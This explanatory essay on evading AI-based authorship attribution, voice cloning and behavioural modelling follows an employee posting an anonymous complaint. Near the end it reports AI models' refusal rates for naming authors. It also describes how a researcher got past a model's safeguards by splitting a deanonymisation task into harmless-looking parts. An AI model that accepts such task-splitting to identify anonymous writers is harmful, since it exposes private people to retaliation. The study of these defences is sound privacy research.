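If the employee cloaked every recording she makes from now on, a forger could still use her conference talk. She could ask the conference to take the talk down or replace it with a cloaked copy, but neither would affect copies that people have already saved. Her voice will probably change little over the next few years, so an old copy would remain useful to a forger.

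Since she can't withdraw her voice, she would do better to make a copy of it less useful. Fan and colleagues mention that cloned voices have fooled identity checks at banks, so she could ask her bank not to accept her voice as proof of identity. Her family and colleagues can hang up and ring back on a number they already have, which is the same kind of separate check that helps against forged emails.

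Cloaking makes more sense for someone who has no recordings online. If they cloak their first recording before posting it, a forger has no uncloaked version to copy. But the forger needs only one uncloaked sample of about ten seconds, which could come from a friend's video.

### When a cloak is still worth using

Cloaks make the most sense against people who copy carelessly and in bulk. A company that collects millions of pictures has little reason to spend time on any one artist. In a reply to critics, quoted by DailyAI, the Nightshade team says it aims to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying artists for licences becomes a viable alternative.

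Even a program that detects cloaks perfectly could help some artists. If a company uses it to find altered pictures and leave them out of its training data, artists who wanted to be excluded get their wish. The cloak fails to protect them only if the company cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway. Cleaning adds some cost, but Pleimling and colleagues' results suggest that it no longer takes much skill.

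Someone who wants to copy one particular person is harder to deter. A prankster who puts a cloaked clip into a cloning website may give up when the result sounds wrong, but a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from the clone has good reason to try a second program or a purifier.

The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak cloak will publish work they would otherwise have kept private. Which concern matters more depends on whether the artist would have published without the tool. For someone who has to show her work online to find customers, a cloak adds some protection, though it takes a little time and may reduce image quality. But a cloak is a bad reason to publish a picture or recording that she would otherwise have kept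 to herself.

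## Disguising typing, browsing and choices

The website where the employee posts her complaint can record how she types, and a search engine can record what she looked up beforehand. Her employer may also want to predict what she will do next, such as whether she is about to resign. Rewriting the complaint or replacing her voice does not affect any of this.

### Typing rhythm

People differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move to the next, and a script on a web page can time both. Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*, point out that an eavesdropper may not need a script. A search box that suggests completions sends data after every key press, so the timing of the network traffic reveals the timing of the keys. Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, does not hide this timing.

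Monaco and Tappert's simplest disguise delays each key press and release by a random amount before the website receives it, while keeping the letters in order. They trained a classifier on typing samples from just over 100 people and used it to identify who typed other samples. The table shows how often it was right.

| Longest delay | Average delay | Short passphrase | Copied sentences | Free answers |
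|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55% | 86% | 71% |
| 50 ms | 26 ms | 41% | 79% | 62% |
| 100 ms | about 55 ms | 27% | 67% | 51% |
| 200 ms | about 125 ms | 16% | 53% | 36% |
| 1,000 ms | about 880 ms | 11% | 44% | 28% |

Typists would not notice the smallest delay, but it protects them only a little. With an average delay of nearly a second, which would make typing miserable, the classifier still identified who typed more than a quarter of the free-text answers, from about 120 characters each. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

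One likely reason is that random delays barely change a person's overall speed, so a slow typist still looks slow. If someone takes 30 seconds to type a sample, delays of up to 50 milliseconds can change the total by at most 50 milliseconds, or 0.2%.

The classifier had trained on delayed typing, so it was an adaptive attacker, the kind that did best in the voice tests. But it was a simple program, and a full complaint is far longer than 120 characters, so these figures may understate the risk. The delays also did little to hide a typist's age. For free answers, the classifier correctly identified whether a typist was over 30 in 72% of cases without a delay and 68% with the longest delay.

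A second method sets the gaps between keystrokes itself and releases each keystroke accordingly. It hid people better than the first method when they typed a passphrase, but worse when they typed longer texts. With an average delay of about 0.4 seconds, the classifier recognised the typist in 37% of the free answers, compared with 30% under the first method.

Some banks use typing rhythm to check a customer's identity, so a person may also want to stop others from copying theirs. Preventing copying can conflict with anonymity. If everyone's software sent keystrokes at the same steady rate, typists could not be told apart by their rhythm, but it would be easy to copy.

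It would be easier for the employee to write the complaint offline on her own computer and paste it into the website, which would then have no typing to time. This wouldn't help on a work computer that logs every key. For such cases, Monaco and Tappert suggest a device between the keyboard and the computer that adds the delays, though an employer might notice it.

### Decoy searches and clicks

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum define obfuscation as deliberately producing misleading or ambiguous data so that surveillance works less well. They see it as a tool for people who can't avoid data collection and don't know what the collector will do with the data. They argue that it doesn't have to work perfectly or forever, since it may be enough to gain some time, make a record deniable or register a protest.

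Nissenbaum also helped create two browser extensions that work this way. TrackMeNot sends decoy queries to search engines, and AdNauseam clicks on advertisements in the background so that the clicks reveal less about the user's interests.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, explain how TrackMeNot makes its decoy searches. It starts with phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It then gradually replaces them with words from search result pages, including the results of the user's real searches, so the decoys move closer to the user's interests. It can also send related queries in quick bursts and click on results, as a person would.

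To test it, Peddinti and Saxena chose 60 people from search records that AOL published in 2006 and replayed a month of each person's searches while TrackMeNot ran. The attacker was the search engine, which had the person's searches from the previous two months and a separate collection of 42,334 decoys. Using standard classifiers, it picked out 49% of the real searches on average and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. It found every real search for some people and fewer than one in ten for others.

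The classifiers depended on the person's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained them on a different person's searches, the classifiers identified none of the real searches by three users. Decoys may therefore hide a new interest better than an old one, although the study did not test this directly.

Peddinti and Saxena also varied the number of decoys for one user. One classifier found 56% of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent ten decoys a minute or far fewer, so they concluded that more decoys may not help. But the 56% measures only recall. At ten a minute, TrackMeNot would send about 432,000 decoys in a month, and the classifier mistook 0.06% of them, or about 260, for real searches. Unless the user made more than about 460 searches that month, most of the queries it labelled as real would have been decoys. It made no such mistakes at one decoy every two minutes. Sending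 many decoys can therefore make the attacker's results less reliable, even if it doesn't hide the real searches.

Decoys can also get the user into trouble. Early critics of TrackMeNot worried that it might search for sensitive subjects such as bombings. TrackMeNot can't disguise a search that contains the user's own name. If an employee searches for her manager's name and "unpaid overtime", a thousand decoy searches about football won't make that search less revealing.

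TrackMeNot is now a poor choice because its last update was in November 2019, according to *The search engine deceiver* (2025). A current language model could write more convincing decoys, but a search engine could also use one to detect them. Houssiau and colleagues, in *Web Privacy*, cite a review that found flaws in every search obfuscator it examined. They add that some developers, including TrackMeNot's, have replied that their aim is to protest against mass data collection. A decoy can serve as protest even if the search engine filters it out, but it then does not hide the user's real searches.

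### Standing out by hiding

A browser gives each website details such as its version, language, time zone and screen size. Each detail may be common, but the combination, called a browser fingerprint, can be rare enough for a website to recognise a user who has deleted her cookies and changed her internet address.

An unusual defence can make a user's fingerprint rarer. If one visitor in 10,000 uses an extension that websites can detect, finding it provides about 13 bits of information, roughly what an employer needs to pick one person out of 10,000 current and former staff. Monaco and Tappert acknowledge that their random delays have the same weakness, because an observer can easily spot the only person using them.

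The remedy is for many people to look the same. Tor Browser, which sends its traffic through Tor, is designed to give all its users similar fingerprints. Someone who adds extensions or changes its settings loses some of this protection. The employee would be better off using such a browser unmodified than combining privacy tools herself. She would also do better to avoid using it on the office network, where she might be its only user.

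### Models that answer as a particular person

A digital twin here is a language model that uses information about a real person to predict their answers to new questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. In the study's 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers excluded questions that overlapped with the interview.

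| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The group's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic data, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these twins was 92% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but giving everyone the most common answer achieves 75% on the same measure. The most common answer matched people's responses 20 percentage points less often than their own repeated answers did. Demographic data closed about 1 point of that gap, the interview 10, and the interview and survey together 13.5. The twins therefore captured a lot about individuals, while a model given only demographic data captured very little.

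The twins were much worse at predicting choices in five economic games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographic data and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. An employer therefore has reason to doubt an interview-based twin's prediction of what salary an employee would accept.

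Other twins have done worse even on attitudes. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people, and reported that its twins were 87% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. On an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic data, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

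The 500 answers helped a little more in predicting how people differ from one another. The average correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.20 for the twins and 0.145 for demographic data, both of which are weak. Park and colleagues' better results may be partly due to their newer model. Their questions also concerned general attitudes, which a life story is likely to help predict, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions put people in unfamiliar situations.

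A company may not need to interview anyone to build a twin. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from existing answers to a German household survey. On 183 questions that they had held back, the best accuracy was 78.8%, again with partial credit, and the highest correlation was 0.59. These questions came from the same survey used to build the twins, so they were probably easier to predict than Peng and colleagues' new ones. Still, an employer with years of detailed staff surveys could try the same thing.

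### False and random answers

Nobody appears to have tested what happens to a digital twin when the person deliberately gives false or random answers, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence.

When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they reduced the interviews to bullet points, which removed each person's way of speaking, it fell only to 68.7%. Declining to answer a few questions or hiding one's style would therefore hardly affect such a model. It can often infer what a person didn't say. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

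Random answers would probably do more damage than missing ones, because they add false information as well as removing true information. But the contradictions might lead a model to give more weight to its other data. With only accurate demographic data, it would still be right about 60% of the time on questions like these.

Consistent lies could make a twin less accurate. A conservative who answered every political question as a progressive would probably get a twin that was wrong about many of her views. But she would have to keep lying across hundreds of answers, in her emails, and to any AI assistant that remembers its users. A few careless true answers could restore much of the twin's accuracy, since a fifth of an interview was nearly as useful as the whole.

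### What other people's data reveals

A disguise changes only the data a person produces, but other people's data can also help to predict her. The 59.3% in the table comes entirely from the rest of the group's opinions. The employee could refuse every survey and still share many of those opinions.

Her friends may reveal more. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017, revised 2019), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell analysed about 31 million Twitter posts from 927 users and the 15 contacts each user mentioned most often. They asked how well an ideal program could predict a user's next word from earlier posts.

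They first estimated how uncertain each word is, in bits. A typical user's own past posts leave about 6.6 bits of uncertainty, the same as a choice among 97 equally likely words. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into an upper limit Π on the share of words that any program could predict:

h = H(Π) + (1 − Π) · log₂(z − 1)

Here h is the uncertainty in bits, z is the user's vocabulary size, and H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a given guess is right, which is at most one bit. With h = 6.6 and z = 5,000, Π is about 54%, close to the 53% average that Bagrow and colleagues report.

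Posts by eight or nine of a user's contacts gave as high a limit on predictive accuracy as the user's own posts did. Extrapolating to many more contacts, Bagrow and colleagues estimate a limit of about 61% from the contacts' posts alone and 64% with the user's own posts added. A platform could therefore keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after the user deleted her account.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because much of any text is predictable just from being in English and covering the same news as everyone else. Posts by unrelated users gave a limit of 51% on how accurately a user's words could be predicted. Using posts by the user's contacts instead raises that limit by about 10 points, and using both the contacts' posts and the user's own raises it by about 13. Contacts therefore supply roughly three-quarters of the information specific to the user and her circle. These figures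 are also theoretical limits on predicting words. Bagrow and colleagues did not build a program that predicts anyone's purchases or votes.

Data about strangers is more useful when the predictor also knows something about the person. Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. The model was right 62.2% of the time when given only a person's demographic data, and 75.2% when it also had that person's interview and survey answers. The employee can therefore still make herself harder to predict by keeping quiet, but less so if her friends write about what she leaves out.

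### Workers who resist AI copies

In China, this kind of modelling became a workplace dispute in 2026. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes colleague.skill, a free tool released that March. It turns a worker's chat logs, reports and presentations into instructions that let an AI agent imitate how they work and communicate. At one gaming media company, a copy of a former employee, made with his consent, answers routine questions and prepares slides. A source at the company said the copy was not as smart as he was.

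Within days of the tool going viral, the product manager Deng Xiaoxian released an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites a document to remove the worker's real expertise while keeping it professional in appearance. China Daily tested it on advice about how to open a feature article. The original advice was to place a character in a specific scene, with dialogue or a decision that reveals the theme. The tool reduced this to saying that an opening "can take different forms", depending on the desired effect. According to Caixin Global (2026), Deng's tool attracted over four million views, and another tool helps workers decide which skills to hand over and which to keep to themselves.

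These reports show that people want such tools, but not that the tools make an AI copy worse. Withholding may work better for expertise than for opinions, because a model can predict many of a person's views from a few others but can't infer an unwritten trick for repairing one particular machine. But the advice about feature articles is standard, so a language model could produce it anyway. The company may also have years of chat logs and reports that nobody rewrote.

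Workers at Meta protested openly after the company began logging their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents to use computers. Meta said it aimed to teach the agents general skills, not to copy individual workers. Flyers in several US offices called the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, 2026), and more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. Meta then let employees pause the logging for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some groups to opt out, according to *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026). The concession was modest, but a pause stops the logging completely, while random delays would only have blurred the data.

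### The cost of acting unlike oneself

Adding decoys to a search history costs the user little. Making one's choices hard to predict costs more, because it means choosing things one doesn't want. Suppose that a program predicts the employee's yes-or-no decisions with accuracy p, and she reverses a random share q of them. Its new accuracy is

p · (1 − q) + (1 − p) · q

If p is 80% and she reverses one decision in ten, the program is still right 74% of the time. To reduce it to guessing, she would have to reverse half of her decisions, which amounts to tossing a coin for each one. This holds for any program that does better than chance.

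False information can harm the person who gives it. Someone who lies about her health to confuse advertisers may get bad advice from a service that relies on her answers. Withholding information can also harm colleagues. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reports that workers are keeping knowledge from one another because they fear that their companies will use it to train AI. A new recruit who needs that knowledge is worse off whether or not the company ever trains an AI to copy its workers.

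It is usually easier to hide one important fact than to become unpredictable in general. If the employee doesn't want her company to know that she may resign, she can look for jobs on her own phone, away from the office network, and ask her friends not to post about it. She can keep behaving normally at work, because a sudden change in her habits might itself suggest that she is about to leave.

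## Testing a disguise against an opponent who adapts

Before the employee posts her rewritten complaint, she can try to trace it herself. She can start by asking a current model who wrote it, but her employer could do much more. A fuller test begins with a simple attack and makes it stronger at each step, so she can see where the disguise fails.

### A test in six steps

First, she should run the attack on an undisguised text about the same subject. Her original draft will do, as long as the attack can identify her from it. She should also test a text by someone else about similar events. If the attack attributes that text to her too, it is relying on the subject or matching texts to people too readily.

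The second step is to test the text with a strong current model at its highest reasoning effort, which catches clues in the arguments and subject matter. The writer also has to check that the model actually attempted an identification. When Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 through the coding tool Claude Code, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the developer interface. If an app returns no name, the model may have refused to answer rather than failed to identify the writer.

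Third, she should tell the model how she disguised the text. In the prompt, she can name the rewriting software, include the instructions she gave it, and list suspects with samples of their writing. This exposes a disguise that works only because the attacker assumes the wording is the author's own.

The fourth step is to test the disguise against an attacker trained on disguised samples, who can learn which differences between people survive the rewriting. If a rewriter shortens everyone's sentences by a third, the person who wrote the longest sentences still has the longest. Such training helped the attackers in the tests by Khan and colleagues and in the VoicePrivacy contests. Few people can train a classifier, but the employee can approximate this test by running her own signed posts and some of her colleagues' public posts through the same rewriter, then giving the results to the model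 as samples.

Fifth, anyone who plans to post more than once should test several items together. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, pooled posts by 20 bloggers. With eight original posts from each, the author-recognition model LUAR identified every blogger. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. An attacker could do better, because LUAR had not trained on rewritten text and compared the rewritten posts with untouched ones. Pooling averages out random variation but not a change that the rewriter makes to every post, and an attacker can correct for that change by rewriting the known posts as well. This test should therefore use the rewritten samples from the fourth step.

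The last step is to check whether the text has kept its meaning and whether the disguise shows. Reading the text is a better test of meaning than a similarity score, which, as Khan and colleagues point out, can stay high after names and specialist terms have disappeared. In one of their examples, a blogger discussed an article, continued an earlier thread and asked for help with the blog's design. A noise-based rewrite kept only the request about the design. To test whether the disguise shows, the employee can mix her complaint with real ones and ask a friend which looks odd. If she then edits the text, she has to repeat the earlier steps.

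Passing this test once is weak evidence. If a model fails on 20 different disguised texts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a run of 20 failures would then still happen about one time in 20. Repeated runs on the same text add much less than new texts do.

### Choosing once while the opponent can wait

All six steps use today's models, but the complaint may stay online for years. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines how this time gap affects cloaks for photographs of faces.

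Fawkes and LowKey are tools that slightly alter a user's photos before she posts them. A face recognition system trained on those photos should then learn the wrong features and fail to recognise her in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. The 2020 *Fawkes* paper reported 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and the program had over 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

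Earlier tests treated the contest as a single round, in which the user cloaks her photos and the company trains a model on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that it has many rounds but can't be an arms race. As with cloaked art, the user can't change the cloak once the company has the photo, but the company can keep looking for a training method that defeats it. If a better cloak comes out later, the company can ignore the newer photos and rely on the old ones, because faces change slowly. A system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise her at 30. The company can also download the cloaking tool and study it, while the user never sees the company's model and can't tell whether her cloak worked.

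To test this, they used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked every picture of that person available for training, then had a program try to recognise the person in uncloaked pictures. Against a standard model, the cloaks raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

They then simulated a company that studies the cloaking tools. It ran pictures of half the celebrities through the tools and trained its model on both the original and cloaked versions. Users who had cloaked their pictures were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate program distinguished cloaked pictures from untouched ones with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could also discard the cloaked pictures and keep any uncloaked ones.

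A company could defeat the cloaks just by updating its software, even if it had never heard of them. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, had a substantial effect only on the model it targeted. The April 2021 version completely defeated its new target and worked against several older models, but it failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey, released in January 2021, worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month.

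Switching to the newer Fawkes did not protect people who had already used the old one. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6% on a model that the new cloak defeated every time when used alone. A single uncloaked picture also greatly weakened the protection.

The LowKey result is the weakest part of the case, because nobody was known to use a face recogniser based on CLIP, and this one was slightly less accurate than the best systems on ordinary pictures. But a company could run its most accurate system first and use the sturdier CLIP-based one only when the first had low confidence in its match. In the tests, this combination lost no accuracy. The original claim for Fawkes was also less impressive than it sounded because, according to *LowKey* (2021), the tests on commercial services used a collection of only 50 images. Radiya-Dixit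 and colleagues think people need laws against this use of their pictures rather than better cloaks.

### How far this applies to text and voice

The argument carries over directly to cloaked voice recordings, and the purification results fit it well.

It applies only partly to a disguised complaint or interview. A cloak leaves the identifying information in the file and hides it from particular models, whereas a good disguise removes it. If a synthetic voice reads out a transcript, no future model can recover the speaker's pitch from the audio, because the synthesiser used only the text. But later models can still exploit what remains, such as the word choice, the order of events and the facts. The employee can therefore separate changes that remove a clue for good, such as deleting a job title, from those that may only hide a habit from current models, such as paraphrasing.

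Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also note that the advantage reverses when someone disguises their face in front of a camera, because the system is already fixed and the person can adapt to it. The employee has the same advantage on the day she posts, when she can test her text against every public model, but she loses it as soon as the complaint is online.

An invented example shows how fast a small risk could grow. Suppose a current model has a 5% chance of naming her from the rewritten complaint, and the chance doubles with each generation of models:

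5% → 10% → 20% → 40% → 80%

After four generations, she will probably be named. This depends heavily on assuming that the risk doubles each generation, which can't last, since a fifth doubling would take it to 160%. If the odds doubled instead, they would rise from 1:19 to 16:19 after four generations, a risk of 46%. Real progress has been uneven. Between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, accuracy rose far more on Reddit comments than on private peer reviews. Desai and colleagues did not compare the two models on rewritten texts, where progress may be slower because rewriting removes some of the clues.

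### Spotting the disguise itself

An opponent who can tell that a text is disguised knows to use an attribution program trained on disguised texts. In 2020 tests by Mahmood and colleagues, the disguises that worked were easier to detect than the altered texts as a whole. Of 127 altered essays, 59 escaped an attribution program, and the best detector had an F1 score of 95% on those 59, compared with 92% on all the altered essays. For blog posts, the scores were 83% and 77%. Escaping probably required heavier changes, which made the text rougher.

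On average, detectors were wrong about 72% of the texts altered by Mutant-X, which swaps selected words, but only 7% of those altered by a program that applied fixed rules, such as deleting text in brackets.

These scores would be worse in practice because disguised texts are rare. In one test, about one in eight blog posts had been altered, and the best detector's precision was 85%, meaning that 85% of the posts it flagged had been altered. If only one post in a hundred were altered, the same detector's precision would be about 28%.

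The traces a language model leaves in a disguised text depend on whether it wrote the text or edited it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with about 40,000 texts written by models and 273,000 human texts edited by models. Model-written text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its words more evenly. Edited text had only slightly more variety and a less even spread, and the main sign of editing was a change in the share of words that carry content. These measurements separated edited text from AI-written text much better than from human text. Neural networks trained to detect editing were better at telling edited text from human text, and combining the two approaches worked best.

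*PADBen* (2025) likewise reports that human text paraphrased several times keeps human-like markers and that detectors tend to miss it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) warns that a model's revisions may change the features stylometry relies on without visible traces. So a detector's verdict of "human" doesn't prove that a text is undisguised. The strongest current models are better at detecting such changes, though. Fable 5.2 recognised most prose that a model had written or edited from a person's ideas.

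### An opponent who expects people to change

Some opponents plan for disguise from the start. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant can then change their features to get accepted, though doing so reduces their payoff. Jury wants to sort people by their original features.

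Their example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, which parents can game by buying books that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so someone who would otherwise be rejected will change from x to an acceptable y only if

c(x, y) < 2

where c is the cost of the change. Suppose each book costs 0.05. Parents will then buy up to 39 books, because the fortieth would bring the cost to 2. A school that wants families with more than 100 books should therefore demand 140. A family with 101 will buy 39 and get in, and a family with 100 won't bother. The school makes no mistakes, but families that deserved a place may have to buy 39 useless books. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) argues that rules which anticipate gaming place a high burden on individuals, and that some groups can game them more easily than others.

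An employer could allow for disguise in a similar way, by accepting a looser match between the complaint and a suspect's emails. But more colleagues who hadn't disguised their writing would then match too.

A classifier would do better to rely on features that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who could get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but the message would then serve no purpose. The employee can easily change her punctuation, but she can't remove the accusation that makes the complaint worth posting. On real spam from a Brazilian social network, a classifier that anticipated such changes beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of how hard features were to change were only roughly right.

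Finding the best rule is easy when each state has its own price, as with books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption unrealistic, because it makes a change between any two states free in at least one direction. Writing doesn't fit the assumption, since a terse writer and a florid one would each need effort to write like the other. Without this assumption, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable, as Hardt and colleagues prove, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for rules that are only locally best. These results offer the employee little protection, because her employer can use any rule that works on her, even if it isn't the best possible one.

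The order of moves is also different in her situation. In the game, Jury commits to a method first, like a website whose filter people can probe and then evade, whereas her employer can choose its method after she has posted.

### What holds the opponent back

Cost protects people mainly from opponents who have many targets. The web-searching agent that Lermen and colleagues built costs $1 to $4 per profile, so running it on a million accounts would cost at least $1 million. Screening for AI prose is cheaper. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a person or an AI had written them. Training an attacker on the output of a particular rewriter takes more skill and time, which few people would spend on an ordinary restaurant review.

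False matches limit even a well-funded opponent. Lermen and colleagues found that an attacker who wants to keep false matches rare identifies fewer targets as the pool of candidates grows.

Retrying adds to the problem, because an opponent usually can't check the answers. Suppose the employee's disguise is good enough to defeat ten models, and each has a 5% chance of confidently naming somebody else, about the rate for DeepSeek's model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them accuses an innocent person is

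1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With an error rate of 0.3%, like Fable 5.2's, it would be 3%. So a careful employer would want other evidence before acting on a name that only the tenth model produced.

### Hiding among people who use the same rewriter

If many people put their writing through the same model, they may start to sound alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance in writing complexity (how much it differs between texts) fell by 21% to 50%. Their detailed results also include two falls slightly under 21% and one rise that was not statistically significant. Current models may reduce the variance by more or less than these older ones did.

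People may remain identifiable even when variety falls. A 50% fall in variance still leaves the typical distance from the average at 71% of what it was. An attacker can also measure many things besides complexity.

To tell people apart, an attacker needs the differences between them to be large compared with each person's own variation. Say one writer averages 20 words per sentence and another 24, and each typically varies by 4 words from text to text. If a rewriter moves the averages to 21 and 23 and cuts each writer's variation to 2, overall variety falls, but the two writers are just as easy to tell apart as before.

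Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess writers' traits, such as age, gender and personality. Rewriting the texts lowered the classifiers' F1 by about six points on average, but F1 stayed above chance. The errors were skewed, for example towards older writers and Democrats, and an attacker who knew about the skew could correct for it.

Malik and Awan had a small Qwen model rewrite texts for clarity and professionalism, then measured how often two programs picked the right author.

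| Texts | Guessing | LUAR, before → after | Program that counts words and characters, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 82% → 15% | 81% → 43% |
| Work emails, 20 authors | 5% | 71% → 19% | 94% → 65% |
| News, 25 authors | 4% | 71% → 70% | 91% → 81% |

The rewritten texts did become more alike, which hid bloggers and email writers well from LUAR but barely protected the journalists, because each covered one subject. A company's only payroll employee would be in the same position. The simpler program also kept much more of its accuracy than LUAR did. Neither program had been trained on rewritten text.

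*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes an attempt to hide students among similar writers by moving each student's text towards the group's average style. This made the students harder to identify, especially for LUAR. But on two of the three collections tested, nearly all the rewriting methods worked about equally well, so aiming for the group's average may add little to an ordinary rewrite.

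Sharing a rewriting tool with many other people helps more clearly when an opponent can recognise which tool was used. A rare tool makes its user stand out, as a rare browser extension does. If a third of the employee's colleagues used the same tool, finding traces of it in a text would only triple the odds that she wrote it. But a popular tool is more worth attacking, and anyone can generate as many training samples from it as they like.

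### When each side gains

Waiting helps the opponent if the text stays available, the author's identity remains worth knowing, and the disguise has only blurred clues that a better model could still detect. Waiting helps most when the opponent, like an employer, has a short list of suspects and plenty of writing from each, because the opponent can then rewrite those samples and retrain the model on them.

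The writer is safer if many people could have written the disguised text, or if being named in two years would no longer hurt her. Someone who complains about a landlord just before moving abroad may need only a few months of protection. The employee may need years, so cutting one detail that only six people knew would help her more than paraphrasing the complaint a second time.

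## Should AI assistants help people avoid being modelled

The employee will probably ask an AI assistant to rewrite her complaint, and after she posts it, her manager may ask the same assistant who wrote it. The assistant can help her without helping him, because she wants to control what her own words reveal, while he wants to identify a writer who chose to stay anonymous. Other users may ask it to write as a particular person, or not to build a profile of them.

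| Request | Whom it could harm | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise my own text or voice | Readers, and anyone the text falsely accuses | Help, and explain what the disguise leaves behind |
| Tell me who wrote this | The writer, and anyone the assistant names by mistake | Decline if a private person chose not to sign the text |
| Write as that person | The person imitated, and people who believe the forgery | Help with open parody or with consent, but refuse to forge |
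| Do not build a profile of me | Almost nobody | Comply where possible, and say what the assistant can't control |

Requests to test a disguise can be hard to tell from attempts to identify a writer. The employee has a good reason to ask a strong model who wrote her draft, since this tests her disguise. But her manager can paste in the posted complaint, say that he wrote it and ask the same question. When unsure who is asking, an assistant could list the revealing clues without giving a name. This would show the employee which details to cut, though not whether the model recognises her. Her manager would learn less from the clues than from a name, and he could find many of them himself by reading closely.

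### What assistants do now

Current models can help people avoid being modelled, but they can also help those trying to model them. In experiments, Desai and colleagues had models disguise texts, imitate Reddit users and try to identify who wrote unsigned texts.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused to name authors more often than the other models, but still on under 2% of documents through the developer interface, even counting answers that Anthropic's own filters blocked. The models also sometimes analysed a text but called its author "anonymous", usually because they had too little evidence. Counting these answers, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. Only 50 of Fable 5.2's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

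In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 26% of the Reddit comments, compared with 1% through the developer interface. Desai and colleagues don't explain the gap. It may come from the tool's instructions, which prepare the model for programming, so the refusals may have little to do with privacy. Still, the gap suggests that companies could make refusals much more common. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

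Even at a 26% refusal rate, the manager would get an answer about three times in four. An attacker can also divide the work into parts that look harmless. Lermen and colleagues describe how another researcher, Li, got past a model's safeguards this way to identify scientists from interview transcripts. They successfully attacked the same transcripts without dividing the task.

Refusals could nevertheless help for a while. The freely downloadable model that Desai and colleagues tested was far worse at identifying authors than Fable 5.2. If the companies with the strongest models made them refuse to identify authors, a curious manager would have to use a much weaker tool until the downloadable models caught up.

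### What the companies' rules leave open

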